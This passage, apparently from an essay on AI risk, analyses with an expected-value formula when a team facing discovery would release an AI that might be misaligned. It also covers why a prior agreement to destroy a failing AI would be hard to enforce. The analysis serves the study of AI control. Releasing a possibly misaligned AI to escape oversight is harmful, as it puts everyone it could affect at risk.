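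Such a rule would be hardest to keep when the team was about to be caught. If the project will otherwise certainly fail, releasing the AI is better under the formula whenever *pA* + (1 − *p*)*M* is greater than *F*. With the original values, *p* need only exceed 5 per cent, compared with 22 per cent at the start of the project. If a second misaligned AI would be much worse than failure, with *M* at −20 for instance, *p* would still have to exceed about 21 per cent. People who expected discovery within hours would be unable to judge reliably which threshold applied or whether their AI met it. They would have to settle both questions beforehand and agree to destroy an AI that fell short. Nobody outside could enforce that agreement, and the team might break it, as the operators at Chernobyl broke a rule about control rods.
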